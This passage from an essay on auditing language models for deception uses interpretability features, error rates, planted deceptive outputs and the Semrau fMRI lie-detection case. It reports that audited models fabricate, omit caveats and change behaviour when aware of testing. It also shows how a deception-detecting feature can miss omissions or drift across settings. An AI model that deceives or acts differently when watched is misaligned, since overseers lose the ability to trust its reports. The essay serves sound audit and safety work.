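The doubtful label removes much of the reassurance that inactivity gives, even though the risk rises only from 0.2% to 0.5%. With a label known to be right, inactivity cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was, compared with about half with the doubtful label.

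The middle column is also an average of two cases, because the label is either right for all 10,000 outputs or wrong for all of them. The feature misses 20 deceptive outputs if the label is right and 95 if the label is wrong. In the second case, it gives the auditor almost no help.

An auditor could hardly detect a wrong label from the number of alarms, since the feature would be active on 575 outputs if the label is right and 500 if it is wrong. An auditor who checks the alarms has a good chance of discovering the mistake quickly, because about 14 of 100 alarms would be real deceptions if the label is right, compared with about one if it is wrong.

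An auditor who relies on the feature being inactive could easily miss the problem. In a review of 100 outputs where the feature was inactive, the chance of finding no deception is 81% if the label is right and 37% if it is wrong. Finding none would seem reassuring in either case. The auditor would need about 1,000 outputs to tell the two cases apart, with roughly two deceptions expected if the label is right and ten if it is wrong. People also have less reason to review outputs that nothing has flagged. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.1, for instance, concentrated on flagged transcripts. This is a good use of limited time but provides little information about what the monitoring missed.

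An auditor can check the label with much less work by planting outputs known to be deceptive. The feature should be active on about 80 of 100 such outputs if the label is right and about five if it is wrong.

An average sensitivity of 80% can also hide a complete failure to detect one kind of deception. The patterns that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1 include making something up and leaving out a caveat that the model considers important, both of which could count as deception. If four-fifths of deceptive outputs were fabrications and one-fifth were omissions, a feature that detected every fabrication and no omissions would have a sensitivity of 80%. When that feature was inactive, an auditor would have strong evidence that the model had not made anything up, but no evidence about whether it had omitted a caveat.

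Sometimes the relevant feature is missing from the map. For the Gemma models, Sun and colleagues kept only features that were active on more than 3% of the text samples. This filter is reasonable for mapping common functions, but if 1% of the samples were deceptive, it would remove a feature that was active on exactly those samples. An auditor who found no deception parcel on such a map should not conclude that the model has no representation of deception.

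### Brain scans as lie detectors in court

Planted cases have a weakness, because a deception that a researcher arranges may differ from one that arises in real use. US courts have considered this problem with fMRI lie detection, which is reverse inference with "deception" as the label. Researchers ask volunteers to lie about some things and tell the truth about others. They look for brain activity that distinguishes the two, then look for the same activity in someone whose honesty is in doubt.

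In *United States v. Semrau*, prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, of defrauding government health insurance programmes. The defence offered scans by Steven Laken, the head of a company that sold fMRI lie detection. One scan suggested that Semrau was telling the truth and another suggested deception. Laken blamed the second result on tiredness and ran a third scan, which suggested truthfulness. The trial court excluded the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2012.

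The courts accepted that researchers had tested the method in laboratories, but its error rate in real cases was unknown. Laken could say only that Semrau's answers were truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. Prosecutors had not known about the scans in advance, so the defence could have kept a bad result private, and Semrau had risked little by taking them.

A 2009 laboratory study by Andrew Kozel, Laken and colleagues shows why the error rate mattered. Some volunteers carried out a mock crime and later denied it. The method classified all nine guilty volunteers it tested as deceptive, but also ten of 15 innocent ones. A positive result would therefore have multiplied the odds of deception by only about 1.5. A negative result would have been much stronger evidence, though nine people are too few to show that the method rarely misses a lie.

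*Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes two more general obstacles. A link found in a group may not hold for a particular person, and a volunteer's reasons for lying in a laboratory may differ from those of someone under real interrogation. Audits of language models face similar obstacles. A label tested on an early snapshot of a model may fail on the released version, and a feature that detects lies told on instruction might miss a lie the model tells to finish a difficult coding task.

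The precedent is less relevant to audits in other ways. The courts had to decide whether a jury should hear the evidence, whereas an auditor can use weak evidence to choose which transcripts to read. In the example above, reading the 575 flagged outputs would uncover 80% of the deceptions with about 6% of the reading. Jurors also had other ways to judge Semrau's honesty, while an auditor may have few other ways to learn about a model's hidden aims. An auditor can also rerun a model with one fact changed, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a defendant's past. An auditor should therefore ask about error rates, as the court did, but need not exclude the evidence.

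### Why safety researchers still want outside references

Patrick Mineault and colleagues make a broad case for learning from the brain in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They argue that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people usually cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore safely and cooperate. Their proposals include training AI systems on brain data and using neuroscience methods to interpret them.

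Most of this doesn't depend on borrowed names. An experiment that separates what a neuron responds to most strongly from what it contributes is useful in a network even if no brain region has a counterpart there. Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience in this way, describing how early researchers offered cells that respond to faces as an answer to how the brain represents objects, and how the field later broke that question into more precise ones. Interpretability researchers could avoid the same mistake without borrowing the word "face".

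Borrowed names also have advantages, and the most important is probably that they don't come from the models involved in the audit. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the investigator, the model that grouped the findings and the model under investigation were all versions of Claude. If they share a blind spot, their agreement will not reveal it. A list of mental states that psychologists drew up for people will have faults too, but they are less likely to be the ones that versions of Claude share.

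A list that exists before the audit can also prompt auditors to look for things nobody has noticed in the model. If researchers name only the features that stand out in the transcripts they happen to read, a behaviour absent from those transcripts will get no name. With a fixed list, the auditor can check whether the model has anything that corresponds to each entry.

Shared names also make it easier to compare models, because the feature numbers in one SAE mean nothing in another. Sun and colleagues paired parcels across models by their descriptions, then found that the activity of paired parcels corresponded more closely than expected by chance.

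In each of these cases, an auditor can use the outside reference to decide where to look without assuming that the name is right. Even a label that fails its tests may lead to a better one. The danger is that the name goes into an audit report before anyone has tested it.

### What an auditor should ask for

The table gives an invented example of the record an auditor should expect for a labelled feature. The feature belongs to a model that people use for coding.

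| The auditor asks for | Record for feature 3307, "deception" |
|---|---|
| Where the label came from | A language model proposed it after reading the 50 passages that most activated the feature; 41 were stories or news reports about fraud |
| Known disputes about the label | Whether leaving out a relevant fact counts as deception |
| Rival labels tested | "Text about dishonesty": active on 62% of honest summaries of fraud cases. "False statement": active on 6% of honest mistakes |
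| Error rates on the behaviour in question | Active on 80 of 100 planted fabrications, 3 of 100 planted omissions and 5% of honest outputs in coding sessions |
| Claim that the evidence supports | "In coding sessions, activity in this feature is a reason to check whether the model made something up" |

The first row should include enough detail to trace a copied label back to its source. Here it also suggests a rival explanation. Nearly all of the feature's top passages are about fraud, so the feature may respond to the topic of dishonesty, and the third row shows that it does. The weak response to honest mistakes shows that a false statement alone rarely activates the feature.

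The feature's response to fraud summaries does little harm in coding sessions, where people seldom discuss fraud, but it could make the feature useless in other settings. Suppose an insurance company uses the same model, and a third of the honest outputs there discuss fraud. The feature would then be active on about 24% of honest outputs instead of 5%. If 1% of all outputs were deceptive fabrications, the probability that an output is deceptive when the feature is active would fall from 14% to about 3%. The company would need to measure new error rates even though the model and the feature are the same.

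An audit also needs enough test cases to estimate a feature's error rates. If a feature detects all 30 planted deceptions, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. This uncertainty matters most for claims that a behaviour is absent.

A figure such as the 43% for Mythos 5.2 is hard to interpret without error rates. In an invented example, the method correctly gives a high score to 85% of transcripts in which awareness of a test affected what the model did, and wrongly gives one to 25% of the others. If p is the true share, the measured share is

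0.85p + 0.25(1 − p)

A measured 43% would then mean a true share of 30%, and the 36% measured for Opus 5.5 would mean about 18%. If the method made no false detections, the true shares would be about 51% and 42%. The same measurements therefore fit quite different conclusions about how common the behaviour is and how much it has increased.

The auditor should ask for the results of every test, including those that went badly. Like Semrau's defence, a developer that audits its own model can repeat a test and choose which result to publish. Outsiders can rely on the results much more if the developer states in advance which tests it will run and what would count against the label.

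The amount of evidence the auditor needs also depends on how the developer plans to use the feature. If the developer uses it to flag outputs for review, the feature only has to predict deception, not help cause it. But a developer that wants to suppress the feature to make a model more honest needs evidence from interventions, such as the third test for feature 2291. Hu and colleagues point out that the result of an intervention can depend on the procedure and the measure of success. The record should therefore state both.

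The conclusion should then match the record. Even if feature 3307 were inactive in every session, "The audit found no deception" would be too strong. A better conclusion would be "The feature was inactive in all 10,000 coding sessions; in tests, it detected 80% of fabrications and almost no omissions", from which readers can see that someone still has to look for omissions in another way.
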